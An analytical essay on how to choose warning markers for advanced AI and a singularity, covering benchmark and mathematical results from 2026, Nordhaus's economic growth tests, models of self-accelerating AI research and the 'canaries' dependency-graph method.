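Sceptics have made similar predictions about language models. In February 2026, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that high scores on well-known tasks, and even correct solutions to open mathematical problems, do not show general intelligence. They look instead for flexible competence that carries over to new situations. Togelius and his colleagues made the more specific claim that a language model was almost certain to fail at a game it had not seen before.

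ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, tests something very close to this by putting a system into small unfamiliar games without telling it the rules or the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that people with no training solved all 135 environments, while every leading model scored below 1%. As a sceptic would expect, Claude Opus 4.6 with hand-built software scored 97.1% on a game the software's builders knew and 0% on one they did not. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that rapid improvement would change the mind of François Chollet, the researcher behind the test, who said it would be real progress toward general intelligence.

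Scores improved within six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup, which lets a model keep notes as it plays. It scored 99.9% with a setup that also preserves the model's reasoning from one turn to the next. Neither setup tells the model how to play a particular game. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

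These are small, turn-based games, and ARC Prize itself warns against treating a near-perfect score as proof of general intelligence. But the prediction of near-certain failure was wrong, and saying now that unfamiliar games never mattered would be changing the standard after the fact.

The same models also do well at largely unrelated tasks. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, according to OpenAI figures collected by AGI Society. Anthropic's general-purpose Claude models have improved at controlling a four-legged robot. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) reports that in August 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do any of a set of robot tasks on its own, and people working with it took 181 minutes to do them. In May 2026 Opus 4.7 did all but one of them by itself in under ten minutes.

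In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* says the systems' makers built them on ordinary language models, with some extra tricks, rather than training them specially for the questions.

The sceptics' argument is weakest when one model, or a family of closely related models, does all the tasks, because it is then much harder to believe that each task has a separate shortcut than when each has its own machine. The tasks may still have something in common that other important work lacks.

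### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics is the best place to look for such a limit because AI's results there are so strong. Between September and late November, AI helped solve hundreds of long-standing open problems, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). How much of the work people did varied a lot.

People contributed least to the formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, which turned a known result into a proof that a computer can check line by line. Anthropic reports that a team of Claude agents worked for eleven days, while people sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement. People wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the task required long, accurate work more than discovery.

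Claude had more room to discover something new when someone asked it to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. It failed, but found a new result about the zeros. Anthropic says that Claude offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two of the company's mathematicians then worked out how the result related to earlier research.

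In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for the flow of fluids. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that the company formalised its results in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra formalised it. AGI Society points out that abilities spread across several systems do not necessarily belong to any one of them. A forecaster who credits Astra with the proof makes the mistake that the Metaculus bundle was meant to rule out.

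On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an internal version of Claude. The next day, the Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, certified the proof as correct in a joint statement. ITHome's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) prints the statement in full.

Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge as saying that he had the idea of combining two approaches from a simpler setting and steered the work to the right version of the full problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that some of Claude's advances went beyond his command of the mathematics. So an expert chose the direction, and a general model did much of what he could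 not have done himself.

People chose this milestone before it was reached. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Zvi also quotes, calls the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He says that earlier in the year, one could still ask whether AI was only solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

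The proof of the Riemann hypothesis seems unlikely to be even a recombination of known ideas. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, but at first glance he thought the full proof was completely different.

Sceptics can still argue that mathematics is special. A proof checker can determine exactly whether an attempt has worked, and most jobs have no equivalent. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky doesn't really deny this. He expects the methods to work on anything with a definite test, but thinks that includes making AI better at making AI. The two positions differ mainly over how much of the work leading to a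 singularity is easy to check.

### Making a milestone harder to cheat

Second Thoughts proposes four criteria for a good milestone. It should be clear and easy to evaluate. It should indicate real impact on the economy and society. It should test what people care about, such as practising law, rather than a convenient substitute, such as passing the bar exam. And it should rule out degenerate solutions, which, like Racter's, satisfy the milestone's wording without the ability behind it.

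These criteria conflict. Artificial tests are clear but can be passed using shortcuts, so the essay favours real work, such as fixing reported problems in open-source software. But once AI can fix the easy problems, people will use it to fix them, and only the hard ones will remain. The share of remaining problems that AI can solve may then stay near zero however much AI improves. Measuring the share of solved problems that AI solved would avoid this, but the figure would lag behind what the newest systems can do.

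The essay also excludes new mathematical theorems that are interesting only because a machine produced them, that depend on a special-purpose system, or that look like flukes. Several results across a variety of fields count for much more than one.

The Riemann proof does well by these rules. The statement to be proved was already in Mathlib, so nobody could dispute its wording. Mathematicians had wanted a proof for 167 years, regardless of who or what found it. Claude is a general system, and the hundreds of other solved problems make a fluke unlikely, even if they are all in mathematics. The proof does less well on real impact, since nobody yet knows what it will change outside number theory. The rules for theorems also don't specify how much credit to deduct for Alpöge's choice of direction. To use the next great theorem as a milestone, forecasters would need to decide beforehand how much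 human help to allow.

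## The view that only signs of self-accelerating research or growth count

On the stricter view, a marker is worth watching only if it measures a process that feeds on itself, either better AI speeding up AI research or machines producing the wealth that pays for more machines. A machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis would show that a machine can do mathematics of the highest difficulty, but not whether it also speeds up the development of better machines.

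### Causes and symptoms

In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, makes the general case for watching causes. He is concerned with AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, and he doubts that it will feel as though it is on its way until shortly before it arrives. He compares this to heating water. Water bubbles no more at 150°F than at 70°F, so someone who watches only for bubbles sees no trend, while someone who has a thermometer and knows that water boils at 212°F can tell that it is approaching a boil.

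His real cases work the same way. In January 2020 few hospitals were overflowing, but Covid-19 infections were growing exponentially, and some people used the case counts to work out what would happen next. Climate scientists project greenhouse gas emissions and use them to estimate future temperatures. A forecaster who only extrapolated from past temperatures would expect much less warming by 2100.

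Karnofsky considered judging AI's progress by trends in how impressive it looks, but gave up on the idea. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, yet telling dogs from cats in photographs was still hard enough for a public contest in 2013. He could imagine AI matching the hardest mental work of insects, then mice, then monkeys. In that case, it might not match even a nine-year-old until just before it could do science. His friends in AI research also disagreed about how important the same result was, with one calling it huge and another calling it minor.

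A thermometer can show how close water is to boiling only because physicists know the boiling point, and nobody knows the equivalent threshold for AI. Nordhaus quotes one candidate, an estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁸ computations a second. The fastest supercomputer passed that speed in 2022, and economic growth did not rise sharply. So a forecaster who tracks causes such as computing speed also needs a theory of how much is enough to make growth accelerate.

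### Nordhaus's model

Nordhaus has such a theory for economic growth. Production also needs labour, energy and materials, so the effect of cheap computing depends on how easily information can replace them.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how readily firms replace labour with information capital, such as computers and software. If information capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, firms use about σ% more of it per worker. If its relative price halves and σ = 1.25, firms use about 2.4 times as much of it per worker, so their spending on it rises by 19% relative to wages. With σ = 0.8, they use about 1.7 times as much, and their relative spending on it falls by 13%. As information capital keeps getting cheaper, its share of firms' combined spending on capital of this kind and wages rises towards 100% in the first case and falls towards zero in the second.

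This matters for growth because the growth of output is a weighted average:

g(Y) = α[g(A) + g(K)] + (1 − α)g(L)

In this equation, g is a growth rate, Y is output, K is the capital stock, A is capital's productivity and L is labour. The weight α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. In a perfectly competitive economy, α equals capital's share of national income.

If σ is below 1, α shrinks toward zero as capital improves. Growth then falls to the growth rate of labour, and output per person stops rising however fast computers improve. If σ is exactly 1, α stays constant and growth is steady. If σ is above 1, α approaches 1 and output becomes nearly proportional to A × K. Because the economy reinvests a fixed fraction of its output, the growth rate of capital is then proportional to A. If A rises by 10% a year, the growth rate of capital doubles about every seven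 years, from 20% a year to 40% and then to 80%, with no upper limit in the model.

Nordhaus simulated an economy with constant labour, capital productivity that rises by 10% a year, and σ = 1.25. After about 70 years, growth exceeded the range of his chart. The pace of technological change was constant throughout, so all the acceleration came from the shift toward capital, the input that was improving.

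Wage growth in the simulation also accelerates, reaching 200% a year by year 80, even though labour's share of income has fallen almost to zero. Vinge expected a singularity to cause mass technological unemployment, but in this model everyone keeps a job. A jump in average wages would therefore be evidence for a singularity in Nordhaus's model but evidence against one on Vinge's list. The result also depends on treating all workers as alike. Nordhaus notes that if machines could replace unskilled workers perfectly, unskilled wages would fall along with the price of capital.

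Consumers can also raise growth by shifting their spending toward goods that are rapidly getting cheaper. This can at most raise growth to the rate of the fastest-improving industry, so it can't produce a singularity. Nordhaus looked for this shift in 89 categories of American consumption since 1929 and found that the categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed growth by about 0.1% a year.

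### The six tests

If an economy were on the explosive path, several statistics should show it. Nordhaus used the same six tests in his 2017 draft and in the final version of the study, published in 2021. He concluded flatly in the draft that the singularity was not near, but in the published article he called that conclusion tentative and put more weight on the tests as an early warning. The results below come from the draft, whose data end in about 2015.

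| Test | Result | Time to singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1 | Ambiguous: about 1 | None given |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s | None given |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive: up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | About 100 years, give or take 20 |
| Capital is rising ever faster relative to output | Negative: it has slowly fallen since 1960 | None given |
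| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Positive, but slow | Over 100 years |
| Productivity is rising outside information technology because of unmeasured gains | Negative | None given |

The first test matters most, because the model produces explosive growth only if σ is above 1, but its result is the least informative. Nordhaus thought the data offered weak evidence about σ, if any. Estimates for capital as a whole are too close to 1 to tell whether σ is above or below it. Estimates for information capital alone appear to be above 1, although σ for the equipment part may have fallen below 1 since 2000.

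Nordhaus's last test addresses an argument by Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, that productivity was exploding and official statistics missed it. Nordhaus agreed that the statistics understate some gains, such as those from mobile phones. But if other industries had been using much better technology than the statistics recorded, their own measured productivity would have jumped for no visible reason, and no such jump had appeared.

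An early draft from 2015 had a somewhat different list of tests. One, described in Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy*, was whether investment goods were getting cheaper relative to wages at an accelerating rate, which they were not.

Some of these tests measure what Karnofsky calls causes, and others measure symptoms. The elasticity is a cause, since it determines whether cheap computing can take over production. A growing share of information capital is nearly a cause. Faster productivity growth is a symptom, like the bubbles, and Nordhaus concedes that it could have other sources. The two negative results on productivity are therefore good evidence that no explosion was under way in 2015, but weaker evidence about how close one was.

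### Where the century comes from

In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year, Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity, at about the time when capital's share of income passes 80%. He therefore estimated when the actual share would reach 80%. In a regression with a break in the trend at 2000, the share rose by 0.47 percentage points a year. At that rate, it would take some 85 years to rise from about 40% to 80%, which gives a date of 2100. His summary table rounds the wait up to 100 years. The 20-year margin on his estimate reflects only the choice of which years to include in the regression.

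The straight line is a smaller weakness than it looks. In the model the share follows an S-shaped path, and a share that starts at 40% with the same initial slope takes about 90 years to reach 80%. The elasticity is a much bigger problem. With constant σ, the ratio of capital's income to labour's is proportional to

(AK/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where AK/L is effective capital per worker. Moving from a 40% share to an 80% share means raising that ratio sixfold, from 2:3 to 4:1. If σ is 1.25, effective capital per worker has to grow 7,776-fold. If σ is 1.5, growing 216-fold is enough, and if σ is 1.1 it has to grow about 360 million-fold. The available estimates of σ can't separate these cases from one another, or from the case in which the explosion never comes.

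The two positive series also have problems. Capital's share of income includes housing and part of the income of the self-employed, and some economists think much of its rise comes from these components or from mismeasurement. Nordhaus projected information capital's share of all capital toward the same 80% threshold, although that threshold came from capital's share of income. The two shares are interchangeable only in the simulation, where all capital is information capital. In the real economy, software and other information assets were 6 or 7% of the capital stock when he wrote the early draft, according to Gulf News.

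Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and 80% by 2100, a very different forecast for nearly the same target. She started from the computing power needed to train such AI, which is a cause in Karnofsky's sense. So most of the disagreement comes from the choice of marker rather than from disputes about the data.

### The series since 2015

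Nordhaus's data stop before modern language models. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* turns his six tests into a running tracker, with fixed rules for deciding whether each series shows signs of a takeoff and how strong those signs are. The rules make it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. But the lab warns that even if all its indicators fit an AI-driven takeoff, they would not prove that one is coming.

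Productivity is the measure most in the news. Fortune (2026) reported claims in February of an AI "liftoff", with American productivity growth roughly doubling in 2025. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics pointed to the information and communication industries, where output rose in the third quarter while employment fell. He blamed earlier job cuts on overhiring during the pandemic, but thought the later ones reflected the effects of AI.

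The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* gives reasons to doubt that AI doubled the whole economy's productivity growth. Generative AI played a part in 4.1% of American working hours in late 2024 and 5.7% by mid-2025. Even if AI had doubled what people produced in those additional hours, it would have raised total output by only about 1.6%, and people mostly used it for smaller tasks, such as help with writing. Heavy use in a few industries could still explain Brown's figures.

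The second test, which Nordhaus marked "negative", should therefore be marked "maybe". One good year of productivity growth isn't enough for a "yes", because American productivity growth also rose during the internet boom of the late 1990s, and the improvement faded within a decade.

The capital tests will be slow to respond. Firms have spent heavily on data centres, but the fifth test measures the whole capital stock, including every privately owned house, office and factory. Nordhaus's trend implies that capital's share of income would rise by about five percentage points between 2015 and 2026, so only a much larger rise would suggest that his estimate of a century was too long.

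### Other models, and the lag

The economist Robin Hanson largely accepted Nordhaus's tests. In *Failed Singularity Model*, his response to the 2015 draft, he added that the best estimates he knew of put the elasticity below 1, which also counts against a singularity. But he noted that Nordhaus had tested one model of a singularity and that many others are possible, and he asked whether anyone could find a simple one that fitted the data better.

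*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which capital becomes more productive as data accumulates. Machines can fully replace people within a task, but the tasks complement one another. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, measured at any one moment, could be below 1, which would give a negative result on Nordhaus's first test. But as data accumulates, replacement within tasks comes to dominate, and output can become infinite at a finite date. A low elasticity today is therefore weaker evidence against a singularity than it is in Nordhaus's model, where the elasticity never changes.

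In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor took Nordhaus's tests as real evidence against a singularity soon, and put the chance of one by 2100 below 50% on economic arguments alone. The contributor also objected that Nordhaus used little data, covering a fairly short period, and a model that made very strong assumptions about technological change. Both judgements seem fair.

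Even if the model were right, growth statistics would still lag behind the advances that drive them. The new system has to be built, firms have to buy it and reorganise around it, and statisticians have to collect and revise the figures. This took decades with steam and electricity. Measured productivity can even dip during the reorganisation, because firms are paying for changes that don't yet produce anything. Economists call this pattern a J-curve.

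The lag matters more if the takeoff is fast. In Nordhaus's simulation the acceleration spreads over 70 years, so a delay of five or ten years would still leave plenty of warning. If AI research sped itself up within a year or two, the same delay would make the growth data useless as a warning. Companies might also keep their best research systems to themselves. The rest of the economy would then have nothing to adopt, and its productivity would stay flat even while AI research was speeding itself up.

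Growth tests can therefore provide stronger evidence for a singularity than against one. Several years of growth above 10% in a rich country would be very strong evidence that something like Nordhaus's singularity had begun. Ordinary growth mainly rules out a slow singularity that works through the whole economy and is already well advanced.

### When the research loop sustains itself

A forecaster who wants earlier evidence would have to look at AI research itself. In some long-standing economic models, spending on research produces knowledge, and knowledge raises the output that pays for more research. If the returns to research increase, the growth rate in these models tends to infinity. Nordhaus mentions the models but sets them aside because productivity had not accelerated and they leave out diminishing returns. The idea is newly relevant with AI because the systems that AI research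 produces can do AI research themselves.

Diminishing returns still decide the outcome. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that the amount of research done per month is proportional to the quality of the AI's software. Let r be the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of the total takes twice as much effort as the one before. If the latest doubling took 12 months, the next one takes

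12 × 2 / 2^r months.

With r = 1, software gets twice as good, which exactly offsets the doubled effort, so the next doubling again takes 12 months. With r = 2, software gets four times as good, and the next doubling takes six months, then three, then one and a half, so that infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. With r = 0.5, software gets only 1.4 times as good, so the next doubling takes 17 months and the one after that takes 24.

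The loop therefore sustains itself only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles software quality. Below that point AI keeps improving, but more and more slowly, even with no people delaying it. Clark's forecast is that an AI will build its own successor without human help, which could happen at any value of r. It would show that the loop had closed, but not whether progress would then speed up or slow down.

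*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes a statistical test for a related condition. It defines p as the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when capability rises by 1%. A singularity requires p to stay above 1, which in the simple example above happens exactly when r is above 1. The test estimates p over a moving window of recent data, with a separate check that physical limits, such as power and memory, are not about to stop the process.

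The exponent p, where capability grows at a rate proportional to its own pth power, is the right quantity to measure, but its value depends on the scale used for capability. If capability grows exponentially, p is 1, but the logarithm of the same capability grows linearly, which gives a p of 0. Test scores can't show whether p is above 1, because nobody knows which scale they are on. A better measure would be the amount of computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance, since halving that amount means the same thing at every level.

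### What AI researchers would watch for

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers what they would treat as signs of self-accelerating AI research. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and most of the others were academics. The sample was not random, so the counts show which ideas some researchers held but are weak evidence of how common those ideas were.

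Coding was the most frequent answer, given eight times. A professor in China would be impressed by a model that wrote 10,000 lines of code without an error, because it could rewrite most of PyTorch, a standard software library for AI. A researcher at a leading company was following the time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the tasks that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. He estimated that it was doubling every four months and that 40-hour tasks were perhaps five doublings away, which would mean spring 2027.

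Other answers were more directly about research. One researcher wanted to see an AI train a 7-billion-parameter model entirely by itself, even if not reliably. A PhD student would count an AI proposing a new method of post-training (tuning after a model's main training) and confirming that it worked on a model of about 30 billion parameters. Another researcher was waiting for models to get better at judging research ideas in fields they had not trained on. Someone else would look at whether companies were keeping their most advanced systems for internal use. Half of the 20 people with a clear opinion on that question expected companies to do this.

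The professor's milestone can be met without AI research accelerating itself. The 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 1,700 times as long as the milestone's 10,000 lines, but it did not produce a rewritten PyTorch or a better model. One of the interviewees, a forecaster, described the general problem when discussing "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a government response. He said that the more concrete the line, the looser its connection to the intelligence explosion that people are worried about.

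Only a few answers came close to the mechanism. Three people wanted to measure uplift, meaning how much faster researchers work with AI than without it, and one of them set a threshold of ten times. But a single measurement of uplift cannot show whether progress is still accelerating, since AI could make research ten times faster and the figure could then stay at ten. To find out whether the feedback loop sustains itself, someone would have to measure uplift repeatedly and compare it with how much the software had improved between measurements.

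Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) come to a similar conclusion in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasts from the research organisation RAND. They consider how much AI is accelerating AI research to be the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains. They suggest that if AI automates more than 50% of AI research, planners should revise any assumption that advanced AI is a long way off. AI companies are in the best position to measure this, but each has reasons not to be the only one to publish the figure, since competitors would learn from it and regulators might act on it. Outsiders can only guess from indirect signs, which Sarma and colleagues consider far less reliable.

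### When half the work is automated

A threshold of 50% sounds like half of the way, but speed doesn't rise in proportion to the share of work that AI does. Suppose that researchers spend half their time writing code and the other half choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. AI then takes over a fraction a of the coding and does it in no time at all. A project that used to take one year now takes 1 − 0.5a years, so research goes faster by a factor of

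1 / (1 − 0.5a).

| Share of coding automated | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times |
| 99% | 2.0 times |
| 100% | 2.0 times |

If coding makes up half of research work, raising the share of it that is automated from 90% to 99% removes nine-tenths of the coding that people still did, but speeds up research by only about a tenth. Automating all coding would at most double the speed of research compared with no automation. The tenfold uplift that one interviewee asked for would also require AI to take over at least 80% of the non-coding work.

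Non-coding work may well be harder to automate than coding. Fifteen of the 25 interviewees distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder. Computing power came up as a limit in 11 interviews, and faster coding would not shorten the wait for chips.

The relation reverses if AI can do every part of the research. Automating 90% of research time then makes research ten times faster, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times faster, so the last few percent add more speed than all the earlier automation. A rise in measured automation from 90% to 99% can therefore make research ten times faster or barely speed it up, depending on whether something the measure leaves out is holding research back.

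Nordhaus's question about substitution also applies within a laboratory. The calculation assumes that a project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, an elasticity of substitution of zero. But researchers can substitute to some extent. When code takes almost no effort to produce, they can write more thorough checks, build better tools or simulate an experiment before using scarce computing time on it. A limit of two times is therefore too strict. How far research can exceed it depends on how well abundant code can replace judgement and chips, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

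Companies like to quote the share of their code that AI writes, but this is a weak marker. It covers only one part of the work and can't go above 100%, so it stops rising just when the other parts start to matter. It also counts lines, while the calculation above depends on time. If AI writes the 90% of lines that took programmers 30% of their coding hours, research goes only about 1.2 times as fast. Nobody would have bothered to write some of those lines by hand, and people may spend part of the time they save checking the rest, which field studies of programmers have begun to measure. A company whose AI writes nearly all its code could be developing new models twice as fast as before, or at almost the same speed.

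## The view that markers should be chosen by mapping what depends on what

Companies quote the share of their code that AI writes largely because it is easy to count. A forecaster could instead work out which advances make other advances possible before deciding what to watch. Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, then researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, proposed a method for doing this in *Canaries in Technology Mines* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2020). They call the resulting markers "canaries", after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. They published a fuller account, *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021), the next year, and a 2024 book reprinted it.

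Proponents of this view saw a gap in existing work. In surveys about when AI will reach some level, experts give widely differing dates without reasons. Projects that track AI progress collect many indicators but don't work out which ones matter most.

### From limitations to canaries

The method begins by asking experts about the limitations of current AI, since nobody is trained to list the steps toward human-level AI. Machine-learning researchers know what holds back the methods they use every day, and psychologists know which human abilities machines seem to lack. Each limitation then becomes a milestone. For example, if a network loses old skills when it learns new ones, the milestone is learning without that loss.

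Next, a group of experts draws a graph, with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would help with the second. In the 2020 version, an arrow means only that progress on the second becomes more likely. A group can also agree on a stricter meaning, such as that the second is impossible without the first.

The experts then look for milestones with many outgoing arrows, because reaching one could make many others possible at once. The 2021 version adds bottlenecks, milestones that every path to some important later milestone passes through.

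Suppose the target is a robot that can cook in a stranger's kitchen, and the experts agree on these arrows:

- judging distance → gripping unfamiliar objects
- judging distance → moving without collisions
- judging distance → pouring
- gripping, moving and pouring → recovering from mistakes
- reading recipes → recovering from mistakes
- recovering from mistakes → cooking in a stranger's kitchen

Judging distance is the canary because it has three outgoing arrows and nothing else has more than one. Recovering from mistakes also qualifies, as a bottleneck, because every path to the target goes through it. Reading recipes is neither, so a robot's ability to read any recipe would be a poor warning sign, even if it looked impressive.

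### The trial on high-level machine intelligence

Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that matches an average adult in the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. This would take less progress than a singularity.

Interviews with 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020 produced 34 milestones, ranging from grammar to conscious perception. Fourteen of the experts worked on machine learning or other areas of AI, and the rest included psychologists, philosophers, mathematicians and neuroscientists. The interviews covered, among other topics, what deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, would never be able to do.

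Cremer and Whittlestone then drew the graph themselves, without the group discussion that the method calls for, and they describe it as one of many possible mappings. The 2021 version has three canaries.

| Canary | Meaning | Abilities it was meant to unlock |
|---|---|---|
| Representations that allow variable-binding | Abstract, separate symbols that can stand for different things | Grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation, flexible memory |
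| Flexible memory | Storing knowledge, recognising when it applies and reusing it | Learning from changing data, continual learning, reinterpreting old data |
| Positing unobservables | Using concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention | Reasoning about causes |

The 2020 version drew on the same interviews but listed only two canaries, variable-binding and flexible memory. The third therefore came from the authors' judgement, not from anything new from the experts.

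Counting arrows shares a weakness with lists of historical milestones, because the count depends on how finely someone divides the list. Cremer and Whittlestone kept each expert's own terms and accept that some milestones may be the same thing under two names. Flexible memory has five outgoing arrows, but two of them lead to "learning from dynamic data" and "continual learning", which have almost the same definition. Cremer and Whittlestone justify both arrows with the same sentence.

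### Variable-binding and mathematics

The easiest dependency to test is whether mathematical reasoning, which the list defines as the ability to find proofs and follow logical deduction, depends on variable-binding. General-purpose models were proving famous conjectures by autumn 2026, so mathematical reasoning has certainly been achieved. It is harder to tell whether variable-binding, the canary, came first.

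*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) illustrates binding with a red, a green and a blue square. Binding assigns each colour to the right square. Algebra requires something similar, because x can stand for any number and the reader must track its current value.

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) reviews studies from 2023 onward that looked for binding inside language models. One found circuitry in LLaMA-13B that fetched the values of variables for several arithmetic tasks. Others found internal tags that tie an attribute to the thing it belongs to. Researchers could change which attribute the model assigned to which thing by editing the tags, and tags from one task also worked in another.

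Researchers observed the canary about three years before AI's most famous proofs, as the graph implies. This order only weakly supports the graph, because everything else models could do in 2023 also came before the proofs of 2026. The finding that LLaMA-13B used the circuitry to do arithmetic is better evidence, since an arrow stands for that kind of causal link, though arithmetic is very different from research mathematics.

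The graph also places grammar after variable-binding, but in this case the warning came too late. Language models were writing grammatical English by 2020, years before anyone reported finding variable-binding inside one, though the mechanism may already have been there. Cremer and Whittlestone had suggested automatically flagging new publications about each canary, but this only works once someone has thought to look for the ability and has the tools to find it.

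Right answers alone don't reveal what an ability depends on, as shown by an experiment in Li and Webb's *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026). They trained small networks on patterns of made-up words. Each network was given a complete example and then had to finish another sequence by the same rule. The last word repeated either the second word, as in "tok13 tok49 tok49", or the first.

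To test whether a network represented the rule separately from the words, Li and Webb changed its internal activity at the last word of the example. They subtracted the average activity for one rule and added the average for the other. If the network used such a representation, its answer should switch to the one the other rule would give.

With a vocabulary of 500 words or more, the answer switched almost every time. With 100 words and two rules, it switched only 5% of the time, although the network already solved about 95% of the problems. The network was using a shortcut based on word statistics. When Li and Webb kept training networks like this one long after they had mastered the task, the switching rate rose sharply. In these networks the ability came before the canary, the reverse of the order in the graph.

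This was a toy task, and real language models train on far more varied text, which probably gives them symbol-like mechanisms early. The experiment also suggests why nobody noticed when models reached this canary. Varied data was the main cause of the signs of symbolic processing, which also appeared in simple networks without attention, the component that lets most language models relate words to one another. If the same is true of large models, they reached the canary without a new invention that people would have reported as a breakthrough.

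It is also unclear what should count as reaching this milestone. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) found that language models retrieve bound items using several signals, including an item's position in the text and the word it is paired with. The internal tags from the earlier studies lie in a continuous space, whereas Cremer and Whittlestone asked for discrete representations. A lenient judge could say that models reached the milestone by 2023, while a strict one could say that they still haven't and that AI advanced in mathematics without it. The milestone of positing unobservables is even harder to date, because its definition covers everything from counting objects to guessing what somebody intends.

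### Flexible memory and continual learning

The graph puts flexible memory before continual learning because an agent that learns over time has to store, retrieve and revise what it learned earlier. In 2026 most agents do this outside the model. The surrounding software saves notes and procedures for the model to read later, while the model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that such agents can learn from feedback in ordinary use, and that one model's stored lessons also help other models. This comes close to the experts' description of flexible memory as storing knowledge in a form an agent can use in new tasks.

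Continual learning is further behind. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gave agents 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on experience from earlier ones. The best of 17 systems, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. Agents had to pass each level to reach the next, so the 47.7% counts levels the system never reached as failures. An agent can also fail because the work is hard, even if it has learned enough from earlier levels. The low scores therefore show that long sequences of work remain difficult, but not how much of that difficulty comes from memory.

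*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) asks whether agents that have finished one machine-learning research project do better on the next, a question that bears more directly on the singularity. It also lists five other benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 for learning across tasks, which suggests that researchers don't consider the problem solved.

Flexible memory has therefore partly arrived while continual learning lags, which fits the graph. The evidence fits less well with the graph's arrow from flexible memory to analogical reasoning, which is based on the claim that comparing things requires retrieving earlier observations. Li and Webb cite work from 2023 in which language models already did well on abstract reasoning tasks, although researchers still dispute whether this was real abstraction. Most models then had little or no lasting memory, but they could compare things because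 everything they needed was in their input.

"Flexible memory" thus seems to combine a short-term ability and a lasting one, which arrived years apart. Cremer and Whittlestone had warned that poorly understood milestones would probably turn out to have several parts.

### When the order is wrong

Suppose researchers showed that the models behind the 2026 proofs had no variable-binding. Then either the arrow from binding to mathematics or the definition of binding would be wrong. The rest of the graph could still be right, although binding would lose one of the arrows that made it a canary. If an arrow means only that one capability makes another more likely, even this result would not strictly refute the arrow to mathematics.

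The graph as a whole is easier to test. Forecasters could fix the arrows and definitions in advance, date each milestone as it arrives, and count how many arrows point from an earlier milestone to a later one. If a graph had ten arrows that shared no milestones, and its makers chose each direction by tossing a coin, they would get nine or more right only about 1% of the time. Such a test would help validate forecasts that are still partly unresolved, which the forecasting experts consulted for *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) placed among the highest research priorities.

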